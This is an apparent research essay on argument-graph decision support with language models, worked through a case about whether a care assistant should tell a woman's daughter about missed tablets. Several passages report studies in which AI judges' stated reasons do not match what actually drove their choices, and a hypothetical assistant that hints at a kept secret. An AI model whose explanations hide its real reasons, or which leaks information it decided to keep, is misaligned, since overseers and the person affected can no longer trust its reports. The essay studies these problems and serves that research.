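The simplest test is to replace an argument with a weak one on the same side. If "her daughter lives ten minutes away" gets nearly the same score as the argument about the health risk, the scorer is rating the side rather than the argument.

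Another test is to hide the root claim from the scorer. It would see "she has missed her tablets for two days, which endangers her health" and rate how likely and how serious the danger is, without learning that anyone is thinking of telling the daughter. An argument's strength partly depends on what it is an argument for, so some change in the scores would be legitimate. It would be more suspicious if showing the root claim systematically shifted the scores towards the answer the model gives when asked directly.

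Reversing the claim avoids that difficulty. The health argument supports "the assistant should tell the daughter" and attacks "the assistant should not tell the daughter", and it should be equally strong in both roles. If both scores stay the same and the root is neutral, the final strengths of the two versions must add up to 1, as 0.55 and 0.45 do. If both versions end above 0.5, the model's scores favour whichever claim it is shown.

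The fourth test adds an irrelevant cue, as Turpin and colleagues did. The closest published design is in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which tested language models as judges of text summaries. In most of its experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the judge had little reason to prefer either. Labels stated whether a language model or an older program had written each summary. These labels could be hidden, correct, swapped, or replaced with impressive but uninformative badges. In one condition, the judge saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct ones.

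They compared three procedures:

- The judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- The judge works through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then gives a verdict.
- The judge writes notes on the same four criteria with quotations from the texts, cannot change them afterwards, scores each summary from the notes alone, and adds up the scores.

Judges using the plain procedure changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases after the correct labels appeared, and working through the criteria hardly helped (76–82%). Locked notes reduced the figure to 5–22%. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, judges who worked through the criteria were more susceptible than those using the plain procedure, while judges with locked notes were less susceptible.

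The evidence is limited because Tapwal and colleagues used five small models and one task, and gave no confidence intervals. The pattern was also uneven, since judges using the plain procedure barely moved towards the swapped labels before seeing the correct ones. Still, the result suggests that dividing a judgment into named considerations, as an argument graph does, isn't enough to keep an irrelevant cue out. Restricting the scorer to evidence it had already written down did help. An ArgLLM also writes its arguments before scoring them, but its scoring prompt asks whether each argument is accurate and truthful, which leaves the model free to use anything it has learned or inclines towards.

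*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* describes a system, ArgEval, that limits the problem in another way. It writes and scores the arguments for each option before any case arises, and attaches a condition to each argument. For a new case, a model extracts the relevant facts, and the program removes the arguments whose conditions those facts don't meet. A care provider's general graph might contain an argument about the danger of missing a certain type of drug for two days. The model couldn't have adjusted that argument's score to suit this woman, because it gave the score before she was a resident. It could still slant the extraction, for instance by recording that she had consented.

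A system can pass all these tests and still conceal part of how it reached its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model produced them.

### The root's own score

When the root's base score is the model's own confidence in the claim, the model judges the claim before the formal evaluation begins. The graph displays this score, so the explanation is still a complete record of the calculation, but no argument supports the score.

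Suppose the model starts "the assistant should tell the daughter" at 0.9. To bring the claim below 0.5, the combined attack must exceed the combined support by more than 0.44, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.44 is just over 0.5. If the attack is 0.7 and the support is 0.3, the result is

σ(root) = 0.9 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.54

and the assistant tells the daughter. From a neutral root, the same arguments would give 0.3. A relative who reads this graph sees a strong case for confidence, a weak case for disclosure and a verdict of disclosure. The only explanation is that the model thought so to begin with.

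When the root starts at a score τ above 0.5, the attack must lead the support by more than 1 − 1/(2τ) to overturn it. The required lead is at most 0.5, when the root starts at 1, so strong enough arguments can always overturn the model's opinion. But in many real disagreements, the lead is smaller than that.

In ArgEval, scoring the root is optional, and the default is 0.5. When a model scores the root, it receives the guideline passages that concern the option, so the score has a source, but the graph doesn't show how the model got from the passages to the score. In the care case, it might be better to set the root's score as a policy. The provider could set it to 0.3 for every disclosure and publish the reason, which is that people can't take back information they have shared. The arguments for telling would then have to outweigh those against by more than about 0.29, and anyone could ask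 the provider to defend the 0.3.

### When the formula does not have the last word

The guarantee disappears when something other than the formula determines the verdict. In the pipeline by Castagna and colleagues, a language model reads the surviving arguments and writes the answer. Like a chain of thought, those arguments are text in the model's context that may or may not have affected its answer, and the experiments with hints are a fair guide to how much to trust them. Jin and colleagues note that most systems in which several models debate also leave the decision to a judge model or a simple vote count.

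ARGORA, their own system, is more complicated. Several models act as experts, each proposing an answer and then supporting or attacking the others' answers. A coordinating model scores the arguments, and the program builds a graph for each answer and picks the strongest answer. Up to this point, the explanation is faithful by construction. The coordinating model then also acts as a judge. It reads the proposed answers and a condensed transcript of the discussion, but not the graphs or their scores, and rates its confidence in each answer.

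If the judge and the graphs give different answers, and the judge's confidence exceeds the graphs' by a set margin, the program looks for a link whose deletion would make the judge's answer win. Among such links, it prefers one whose deletion brings the graphs close to the judge's ratings while changing few strengths. If the deletion improves the overall balance between agreement with the judge and disruption to the graphs, the judge's answer becomes final.

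In the care case, suppose "tell the daughter" has the graph in the table above and ends at 0.35, while "keep the confidence" is a single argument at 0.5. The judge rates telling at 0.8 and keeping the confidence at 0.2. Either of two deletions would make telling win. Cutting the objection to the health argument raises telling to 0.55, and cutting the woman's request raises it to 0.70. Cutting the request brings telling closer to the judge's rating. It also disturbs the graph less, because it changes only the root, by 0.35, while cutting the objection changes the health argument and the root by 0.6 in total. So if the program overrides the graphs at all, it disconnects the woman's request for confidence.

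ARGORA records the override in its report, so nobody need be deceived. But the system decided to tell the daughter because of the judge's 0.8, not the edited graph, and no argument explains that number. Jin and colleagues describe the judge as structurally independent because it can't see the graphs, but it is the same model that scored them, so it may well make the same errors.

The override gained little in their tests. With DF-QuAD and GPT-4o mini, it raised accuracy by 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points on two of seven question sets, lowered it by 0.2 points on another, and left it unchanged on the other four. These differences amount to one or two questions per set. A provider who values the explanation could instead consult a person when the judge and graph disagree.

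### Stated weights and the weights behind choices

Researchers can check whether the importance that models assign to considerations matches their behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), by two of the researchers behind ArgLLMs, did this with choices that have no right answer. A model had to choose between two options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on four attributes: efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every pair involved a trade-off. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. In a separate request, it scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was, much as an ArgLLM scores arguments.

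The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to 400 such problems to infer how much each attribute actually influenced the choices, and tested it on 100 others. They did this for drugs, public policies and software, with four families of language models, including GPT-5-mini. The inferred weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a language model named matched the one with the most inferred influence only 61.0% of the time. The ArgLLM-style scores did no better, at 61.3%.

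Some of these mismatches mean little, because two attributes may matter almost equally. Where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, the mismatch rate was 11.0% for the named attribute and 18.8% for the scores. The inferred weights are also a reconstruction, and the true causes could be more complicated. To test the weights, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named and inferred attributes differed and deleted one or the other from the problem. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the named one changed it in 36.0%.

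The scores were more stable than the direct answers when the researchers listed the attributes in a different order, swapped the two options or repeated the question, but they were no better at revealing what drove the choices. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a score is a faithful report. Freedman and Toni suggest that the scores may be more useful as a "stable and contestable scaffold" for decisions than as a view into the model's priorities. That seems right for the care case. In an ArgLLM with a neutral root, the weights of 0.8 for health and 0.7 for confidentiality determine the decision, whatever the model would have chosen by itself. But the provider can't read them as a description of how the same model will treat confidentiality in an ordinary conversation, where no formula is involved.

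*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values a model states with those its advice expresses, using 4,941 conversational dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. For each dilemma, a model stated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and another model identified the values expressed. The researchers measured the match with an F1 score, where random labels would get about 0.30. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they answered at once. Reasoning before answering lowered the score for three of them, including GPT-4o (from 0.45 to 0.42), and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

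The low scores partly reflect the method. Advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral towards it, and short advice can't express ten values. The labels from the model that identified values also matched those of human annotators only moderately well (Cohen's κ of about 0.62). Even so, two of GPT-4o's weakest matches were for self-direction and benevolence, which its answers often listed as values that advice should encourage. These are roughly the values at stake in the care case.

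A formal step closes this gap for the verdict, because a program that receives a value ordering applies it exactly. The gap can reopen if a language model then writes the assistant's messages. For example, the verdict may be to keep the woman's secret, but when her daughter asks how things are going, the model may answer, "She's had a difficult couple of days with her tablets."

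## Contesting a decision by editing the argument graph

Once the assistant has sent the daughter a message like that, the woman can complain, but her daughter will still know what it said. To change the decision, the woman has to see the argument graph and dispute it before the assistant acts. The decision is contestable only if her dispute can change it in a predictable way, which arguing with a chatbot can't guarantee.

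Leofante and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper, *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation*, that argument graphs suit this purpose. According to *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, they argued this because argumentation already supports explanation, interaction and conflict resolution. Leofante and colleagues also sort contestable systems by what people contest, who contests it, and how. In the care case, the woman contests the root's final strength by editing the graph.

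The word "needs" seems too strong. A care provider could publish a points sheet, perhaps giving three points to a serious health risk and two to a request for confidence, and the woman could dispute a score just as predictably. A graph is better when she raises something the sheet's designers never thought of, because she can attach her objection to the exact statement she disagrees with.

### What EU law grants

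Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, such as a record of missed tablets, which require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

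Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have similarly serious effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether a home-care assistant that passes on a secret would count as a high-risk system, or whether the disclosure is "significant" enough for Article 22.

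Neither article requires that an objection have a predictable effect. The GDPR gives the woman access to a human who can review the decision. An editable graph could help that person, but a provider that offered only the graph would not be offering human intervention.

### Two properties and a proof

Freedman and colleagues make "predictable" precise with two properties. σ denotes the final strengths in the original graph, and σ′ denotes those after an edit. As before, a pro argument has an even number of attacks on its path to the root, and a con argument has an odd number.

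Base score contestability concerns changes to a score. If an edit raises the base score of one argument β, so that τ′(β) > τ(β), and changes nothing else, then

σ′(root) ≥ σ(root) if β is a pro argument

σ′(root) ≤ σ(root) if β is a con argument

Under argument relation contestability, the same two inequalities hold when an edit adds one argument β and one link from β to an existing argument, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The properties also apply in reverse, to lowering a score and removing an argument.

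Freedman and colleagues proved that DF-QuAD has both properties for trees of any depth and width, so the woman can work out before making an edit whether it will raise or lower the root's strength. The table starts from the graph with the health risk at 0.8, her request at 0.7 and a neutral root.

| Edit | Root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | tell |
| Lower the health risk from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.45 | do not tell |
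| Raise the request from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.45 | do not tell |
| Attack the root with "her nurse already knows", scored 0.6 | 0.46 | do not tell |
| Attack the health argument with "her blood pressure was normal this morning", scored 0.1 | 0.51 | tell |

Every edit moves the root's score in the direction the properties predict, but the last edit doesn't change the verdict. The properties guarantee only the direction of the movement, so an edit may not change the decision.

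The second property also doesn't determine the new argument's own score, so someone has to choose a number from 0 to 1. If the language model scores "her nurse already knows" at 0.05, the woman has exercised her right to add an argument, but the root falls only to about 0.54. If she scores it herself, she can choose whatever number gets her the decision she wants.

People can also easily misjudge whether an edit will strengthen or weaken their case. Freedman and colleagues' illustration of the first property calls an argument with a single attack on its path a pro argument, although it is a con argument by their definition. Someone who followed the illustration would raise that argument's score, expecting it to help, and weaken their case instead. A program that shows the result of an edit before saving it would reveal this mistake.

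The proof covers trees, in which each argument has one path to the root. In a graph built from a debate or a care file, one argument may affect several others. Suppose the file records that the woman stopped the tablets on purpose because they made her dizzy. This supports both the health argument, since she will probably go on missing them, and her request, since she made a considered choice. Raising its score pushes the root's score up through one path and down through the other. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* gives no guarantee for links with several paths to the root, because the result depends on the number and strength of the paths.

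### When an edit changes nothing

Both inequalities allow the root to stay where it is, and the earlier example of a health argument with strength 1 comes close to this. With a neutral root and n attackers, DF-QuAD gives

σ(root) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

The product is above 0 as long as every attacker scores below 1. If the five reasons for secrecy from that example each score 0.9, the root's final score is 0.500005. The assistant would tell the daughter, even though a screen showing two decimals would display 0.50.

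Adding reasons against disclosure cannot change the verdict here, though it is the natural way to object. The woman has to lower the health argument's score or attack that argument directly. An attack with strength o reduces the health argument's strength from 1 to 1 − o, so against a request with strength 0.7, any attack of 0.3 or more reverses the verdict. An attack of 0.5, for instance, lowers the root to 0.4. If the health argument has a supporter with strength 1, such as a doctor's letter that the model trusts completely, she has to attack the letter instead.

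Quadratic energy satisfies the strict versions of both properties, with < and > in place of ≤ and ≥, except at the extremes. For example, an argument that starts at 0 can't fall further. With this formula, a health argument scored 1 and a request scored 0.7 put the root at about 0.54, and adding another reason for secrecy, scored 0.9, lowers it to about 0.37.

A strict inequality guarantees that the root will move, however slightly. Adding an objection scored 0.05 to the earlier health risk at 0.8 lowers the root by about 0.0002 under quadratic energy, which has the strict guarantee, and by 0.02 under DF-QuAD, which lacks it. For someone trying to change a decision, the size of the change matters more than a guarantee that it is never zero, and neither property covers size. A designer who uses DF-QuAD could avoid the worst cases by capping every base score at, say, 0.95.

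### Changing how much an argument counts

The woman may accept that missing her tablets is dangerous and still think this has little to do with whether her daughter should know. Lowering the health argument's score from 0.8 to 0.6 misrepresents her objection, because a lower score means that the danger is smaller or the argument worse than the model estimated.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* also lets her set weights between 0 and 1 on the links, like those in Han and colleagues' method for debates. The paper describes changing a base score as changing how far one believes the argument, and changing a weight as changing its relevance to the discussion. If she sets the weight on the health argument's link to 0.75, the argument counts for 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the root falls to 0.45 as before, but the record now shows whether she disputes the argument or its relevance. This matters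 because a pharmacist could check a claim that the danger is smaller, but not a claim that it isn't her daughter's business.

The researchers then work backwards, asking which weights would give a root a desired final strength. They prove that the possible strengths form a continuous range and show how to find its two ends. The highest strength comes from giving every support weight 1 and every attack weight 0. The lowest comes from giving attacks on the root weight 1 and supports for it weight 0, while keeping supports at 1 and attacks at 0 elsewhere. In the care graph that includes the 0.5 objection to the health argument, the root's strength is 0.35, and new weights could move it anywhere from 0.15 to 0.90. If the root is neutral and has at least one non-zero argument on each side, weights can always be chosen to produce either verdict.

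Their algorithm finds the weights by small steps. It measures how fast the root changes as each link's weight changes:

∇ = the limit of (σ′(root) − σ(root)) / ε, as a small change ε in that weight shrinks to 0

It then adjusts every weight in proportion to this number, keeps the weights between 0 and 1, and repeats until the root is within 0.01 of the target. In the care graph, the numbers are +0.20 for the health argument's link, −0.35 for the request's and −0.20 for the objection's, which equal the contributions found earlier by deleting each link. Suppose someone wants the assistant to tell the daughter. The health link already has weight 1, so it can't rise. With a step size of 0.5, the root reaches 0.51 after two rounds. The request's weight falls the most, to 0.65, because it had the most influence, and the objection's falls to 0.80.

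In a test on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, the algorithm reached its target every time under all three semantics tried, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The median run took less than 0.12 seconds. The target was always the midpoint of the possible range, and the arguments were random numbers with no content, so the test shows that the weights are easy to find but doesn't show whether they are reasonable.

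The paper's running example is a film recommender. A film scores 0.827, a user thinks it deserves 0.3, and the algorithm searches for weights that produce 0.3. This makes sense for films because the weights represent the user's taste, and the user is the authority on that. In the care case, the same algorithm would give the woman weights that favour secrecy and her daughter weights that favour disclosure.

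### Contesting the rule for all cases

Even if the woman wins her dispute on Monday, the language model will write a new graph when she misses a dose on Thursday, and it may score the health risk at 0.8 again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls this kind of dispute local contestation, because it leaves the logic behind the decision unchanged. Its ArgEval system allows global contestation, in which a correction prompted by one case also applies to later ones.

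ArgEval can do this because it writes and scores its arguments, and attaches a condition to each, before any case arises. First, a model reads the policy documents in short passages and lists the possible decisions, recording which passages mention each option and which options are variants of others. ArgEval then uses those passages to write and score arguments for and against each option. A model also turns each argument's condition into a test that a program can run, such as "performance status is 49 or lower", and adds the facts the test needs to a shared list. When a case arrives, a model extracts the facts on this list. If an argument's condition fails, the program deletes that argument and any arguments beneath it.

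People can contest the list of options, the general graphs, the facts extracted for a case, or the descriptions that specify which facts the model should extract. Correcting an extracted fact affects only that case, while changing any of the others affects every later case the change applies to.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model listed 179 treatments from four clinical guidelines, which the researchers cut to nine common ones. They wrote 360 short patient descriptions by combining four factors that affect treatment (age, a tumour marker called MGMT, general functioning and tumour location) with the patient's sex, which should make no difference. An oncologist helped write and review rules that labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels. A score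 counted as a match if it fell in the range for its label: 0.5 to 1 for recommended, 0.25 to 0.75 for maybe, and 0 to 0.5 for not recommended. A second measure, NDCG, compared the ranking of the treatments with the ranking implied by the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For the contestation test, the researchers deliberately picked a version with middling results and looked at one patient. It correctly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy (40 gray, a unit of radiation dose), but it ranked a longer course of 60 gray and surgery, both unsuitable, above a suitable chemotherapy drug. They made two corrections:

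- In the general graph for the 60-gray course, four supporters outweighed two attackers, which rightly said that older patients usually do better with the shorter course. The researchers raised the attackers' scores and lowered the supporters' slightly, until the option fell just below 0.5 for this patient.
- The graph for surgery already contained the right arguments against operating, but the model had failed to infer from "tumour of the thalamus" that they applied. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts to extract.

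Across all 360 patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more labels. NDCG rose from 0.965 to 0.978. Both results were better than any other method the researchers ran on the same language model achieved.

Two small edits produced a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The people making the corrections knew the right answers, and the 360 patients differed in only four relevant ways. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so correcting one description could affect 120 of them. The researchers report only the combined effect of the two edits, and they contested only one case, so the result doesn't show how often a correction made for one patient would make things worse for others.

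The researchers define global contestability to mean that an edit prompted by one case can, but need not, improve results on others, as measured by a metric chosen in advance. They suspect that ArgEval's results varied so much between settings because any flaw in a general graph affects every case that uses it. A bad correction to the graph would affect all of those cases too.

Suppose a care provider has a general graph in which missing a blood-pressure drug for two days scores 0.8, and the woman persuades the provider to lower this to 0.6. The next resident, whose request for confidentiality also scores 0.7, takes clonidine, a blood-pressure drug that can cause a dangerous rebound when stopped suddenly. The assistant doesn't report this resident's missed doses either. A better correction would limit the original argument to drugs with a rebound effect, keep its score at 0.8, and add an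 argument with a lower score for other blood-pressure drugs.

Disclosure cases have no answer key, so a provider couldn't measure whether a global edit had improved its decisions. But it could rerun its past cases with the edited graph, which takes little computing, and have staff review every case whose verdict changed. They would easily spot an edit that reversed one decision for the reason the woman gave and forty others for reasons no one intended.

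### Who may edit, and on what grounds

Freedman and colleagues' two properties do not restrict who edits the graph or why. Suppose the woman lowers the health risk to 0.6, which puts the root at 0.45. Her daughter, who has access to the same graph, then attacks the request with "she has seemed confused lately", scored 0.3. The request falls to 0.49 and the root rises to about 0.56, so the assistant should tell the daughter. The woman and her daughter can keep replying to each other. Because the formula responds predictably to every edit, whoever edits last decides the outcome unless someone sets rules for editing.

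In this example, the daughter could not take part before the decision without learning the secret, because the graph includes the missed tablets. To give both sides an equal hearing, the provider would have to appoint somebody, perhaps a nurse who already knows about the tablets, to argue for disclosure on her behalf.

In Freedman and colleagues' example of contestation, a user objects that an argument against a claim rests on a fallacy and lowers the argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5. This changes the system's verdict on the claim from false to true, which is correct. Other people could examine the user's reason for the edit, but the fallacy doesn't establish that 0.5 is the right score, and a user who disliked the answer could have made the same change. A provider could ask for different kinds of reasons for different kinds of edits.

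| Edit | Who might make it | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a factual argument, such as the risk of two missed doses | A pharmacist or nurse | Drug information or the care record |
| Add a missing consideration | Anyone entitled to know about the case | The argument itself, which others can then attack |
| Change how much the woman's privacy counts | The woman | Her own word, if she is competent |
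| Change the threshold or the root's starting score | The provider, for all residents | A published policy |

In the third row, the woman effectively has a veto. If she sets her request to 1, the combined attack is 1, and the root can't rise above 0.5 whatever anyone adds on the other side. The same quirk made an overconfident health argument unbeatable. Others can get past her veto only by attacking the request itself, for example by arguing that she didn't understand what she was asking for. That may be the right thing to argue about. Many people would say that a competent adult should have a veto over their own medical information, and that others should be able to question only whether the person is competent and whether anyone else is in danger. If they are right, the provider could write the veto down as a rule and use the graph only for the cases the rule leaves open.

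Rules about grounds still depend on someone enforcing them. A daughter who wants to be told can present her preference as a fact, and a busy reviewer may accept "she has seemed confused lately" without asking when this happened or how she usually seems.

### Whether people notice a bad argument

Contesting a decision by editing the graph assumes that people who read it can tell good arguments from bad ones. The ArgLLMs and ArgEval papers leave user studies to future work, and the claim-checking results that Dejl and colleagues cite for their app don't show whether readers can do this.

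The closest recent evidence comes from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides who is right. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online. Participants saw pairs of statements about little-known scientific developments, such as lab-grown embryo models, and chose which statement in each pair was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one statement and limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again.

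Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028). Another group talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while its members became more confident.

This gives some support for showing people both sides, as an argument graph does and a chatbot's single explanation usually doesn't. But the benefit is modest, since more than four in ten people in the debate group still chose the false statement after the debate. The group had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters could also answer each other, whereas a graph of depth 1 contains no replies.

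The task differs from contestation in a more basic way, because participants picked a conclusion and were not asked which argument was faulty or what score it deserved. They could pick the right statement without noticing the flaw in the argument for the wrong one. The statements also had right answers. Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because a change of mind on one would not show that people were judging better, and they plan a separate study with other measures.

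According to the title of a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann, people's prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems more than its actual quality does. If that holds for care decisions, people will tend to lower the scores of arguments whose conclusions they dislike, thinking that they are correcting mistakes. The woman and her daughter could both edit the graph in good faith and still change it in opposite directions.

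Carro and colleagues also combined participants' individual answers after the debate into group votes, weighted by each person's confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups discussed the question after reading the debate, accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). So a provider reviewing a decision may do better to have several staff members separately mark the arguments they doubt, and then count the marks, than to hold a meeting.

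Replacing the staff with another language model looks riskier. Debate helped GPT-5.2 as a judge (84.8% to 90.4%), but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse (85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance). In panels of Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

An experiment on contestation could give all participants the same graph for the care case, with one false statement planted in it. Half would represent the mother and half the daughter, and each could make one edit. If people can contest on good grounds, most should target the false statement, even when it helps their side. If most instead target the strongest true argument against their side, the system is predictable and editable, but the edits measure what each party wants.

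## Noisy strength scores and the stability of the verdict

Scores can change even if nobody edits the graph. A language model's output partly depends on chance, so a model that scores the health risk at 0.8 on one run might score it at 0.7 on the next. DF-QuAD would still calculate the result exactly, but the new score might lead the assistant to keep a secret that it would have disclosed after the first run. How often this happens depends on the size of the errors in the scores, which we can only judge if we know what the scores are supposed to measure.

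### What a base score measures

A score from 0 to 1 could mean the probability that an argument is true, how much it bears on the claim, how far it would persuade a listener, or how confident the model is in its assessment. In the care case, the record shows that the woman is competent and asked for confidentiality, so a scorer that rates truth should put her request close to 1. The health argument should score lower, because whether two missed doses endanger her depends on the drug, and so the assistant keeps the secret. A scorer that rates how persuasive each argument would be to a worried family would probably score the health argument higher.

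The ArgLLM scoring prompt mixes all four. Freedman and colleagues ask the model for one percentage that covers how compelling, relevant and truthful an argument is, and they label it the "likelihood that the considered argument is valid". They also tried prompts for a "certainty score" (clarity, logical coherence and evidence) and a "quality score" (factuality, relevance and effectiveness).

The chosen prompt was not the most accurate in every set-up. With arguments from the debater prompt and a neutral root, it averaged 59.1% accuracy on factual claims, while the quality prompt averaged 63.4%.

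The likelihood that a reason is legitimate is also different from its weight. A model could assign a 95% probability that the daughter's peace of mind is a legitimate reason to tell her and still rate it as a minor one. If the score is a likelihood, this argument gets 0.95 and beats a serious reason that gets only 0.70.

People can check likelihood scores for factual arguments against outcomes. About 80% of the arguments that a model scores at 0.8 should turn out to be valid. This check isn't possible for "her request is a strong reason to stay silent", because people don't agree on which moral arguments are valid. A moral score can only be off relative to something else, such as the model's average over many runs or the ratings that a group of people would give.

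### How much error the verdict can take

Take the depth-1 graph with the health risk at 0.8, the request at 0.7 and a neutral root. If the two scores have errors e₁ and e₂, the root becomes

σ(root) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.1 + e₁ − e₂)

The assistant tells the daughter as long as e₂ − e₁ is below 0.1, where e₁ is the error in the health score and e₂ is the error in the request score. The verdict therefore can't change if both errors are smaller than 0.05 in size. If the health score drops by 0.05 and the request score rises by 0.05, the root is exactly 0.5 and the verdict reverses. For any graph of this shape, the verdict holds as long as both errors are smaller than the root's original distance from 0.5.

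Now suppose that the scores vary by chance around 0.8 and 0.7, with independent, normally distributed errors that each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, so the request outscores the health argument in about 24% of runs. Two runs on the same facts would give opposite verdicts about 36% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. With one argument on each side and a neutral root, an error that raises both scores equally cancels out. But a scorer biased towards telling the daughter raises the health score and lowers the request score, and these errors add up. The table shows how often the verdict flips under different assumptions.

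| Standard deviation of each score | Errors partly shared (correlation 0.5) | Errors independent | Errors exactly opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 36% | 40% |

The figures are approximate, since real scores can't go above 1, and the standard deviations are assumptions, not measurements.

Shared errors stop cancelling once the graph has a second layer, because inflating an objection's score weakens the argument it attacks. Suppose an objection scored 0.1 attacks the health argument, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.72, which still narrowly beats the request at 0.7. If a generous scorer adds 0.1 to all three scores, the health argument still ends at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but the request rises to 0.8 and wins.

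A deeper graph isn't always more fragile, though, because the margin matters more than the number of scores. With the objection at 0.5, the root was 0.35, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in all three scores would reverse that verdict only about 1.5% of the time.

### When the formula decides

Some verdicts can flip without any error in the scores if a different rule combines them. Suppose the health risk supports the root with a score of 0.9, while her request and her nurse's already knowing each attack it with a score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the attackers combine to 0.75, so the root ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 and the assistant tells the daughter. Under quadratic energy, the attackers add up to 1.0, so the energy is −0.1, the root ends at about 0.495, and the assistant keeps the secret.

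When strengths are added, two arguments of 0.5 outweigh one of 0.9, but under DF-QuAD it takes four. Measuring the scores more accurately won't settle which formula to use.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, object that existing formulas can give very different results even on simple graphs. In one of their examples, a claim starts at 1 and has seven attackers and five supporters, all of strength 1. Quadratic energy puts the claim at 0.2, the same as if it had only two attackers. DF-QuAD leaves it at 1 because both sides have reached their maximum. The researchers think a nearly balanced debate should move the claim only a little, and one of their formulas gives 0.9 or 0.75, depending on a setting.

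Their formulas give more sensible results when a debate has many arguments, but they would reach the same verdict as quadratic energy in the care case. With a neutral root and a single layer, every formula in their comparison except DF-QuAD favours the side with the larger total score.

In Freedman and colleagues' supplementary results on factual claims, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy had identical accuracy for every model and dataset when there was one argument on each side and a neutral root, because both formulas favor the side with the higher score. In the other settings, the gap reached five percentage points (57% against 52%, for Mistral on medical claims at depth 2). On 500 claims, a gap of that size means that the two formulas disagreed on at least about 25.

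### Four ways to obtain a score

Instead of asking a model for a number, a system can estimate the model's confidence from its behaviour. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four methods in ArgLLMs:

- Direct prompting asks the model for a percentage, as in the original system.
- Semantic entropy generates ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.
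- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge how similar the ten answers are and measures how far they lie from their centre.
- LUQ uses a second model to judge how far the ten answers imply or contradict one another.

They tested the methods on 500 claims from each of Freedman and colleagues' three datasets, with three fairly small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini), depths 1 and 2, and either a neutral or an estimated root, for a total of 36 settings. Semantic entropy needs the probabilities of the model's words, so they couldn't run it with GPT-4o mini.

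| Method | Settings tested | Best | Not best, but not significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| LUQ | 36 | 10 | 13 |
| Semantic entropy | 24 | 1 | 15 |
| Eccentricity | 36 | 1 | 8 |

The "best" column adds up to 37 because one setting was a tie. Direct prompting led the next-best method by up to 14.6 percentage points and never trailed the best method by more than 2.8. It also takes the least compute, since the other three methods need ten samples and a second model.

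Some of the accuracy in these experiments came from the model's direct estimate of the root and not from the arguments. With GPT-4o mini, depth 1 and a neutral root, eccentricity scores gave 51.2% accuracy on claims about common misconceptions, barely better than chance. When the model also estimated the root, accuracy rose to 72.2%, even though the argument scores were nearly uninformative. A care assistant with a neutral root would not have that estimate to start from.

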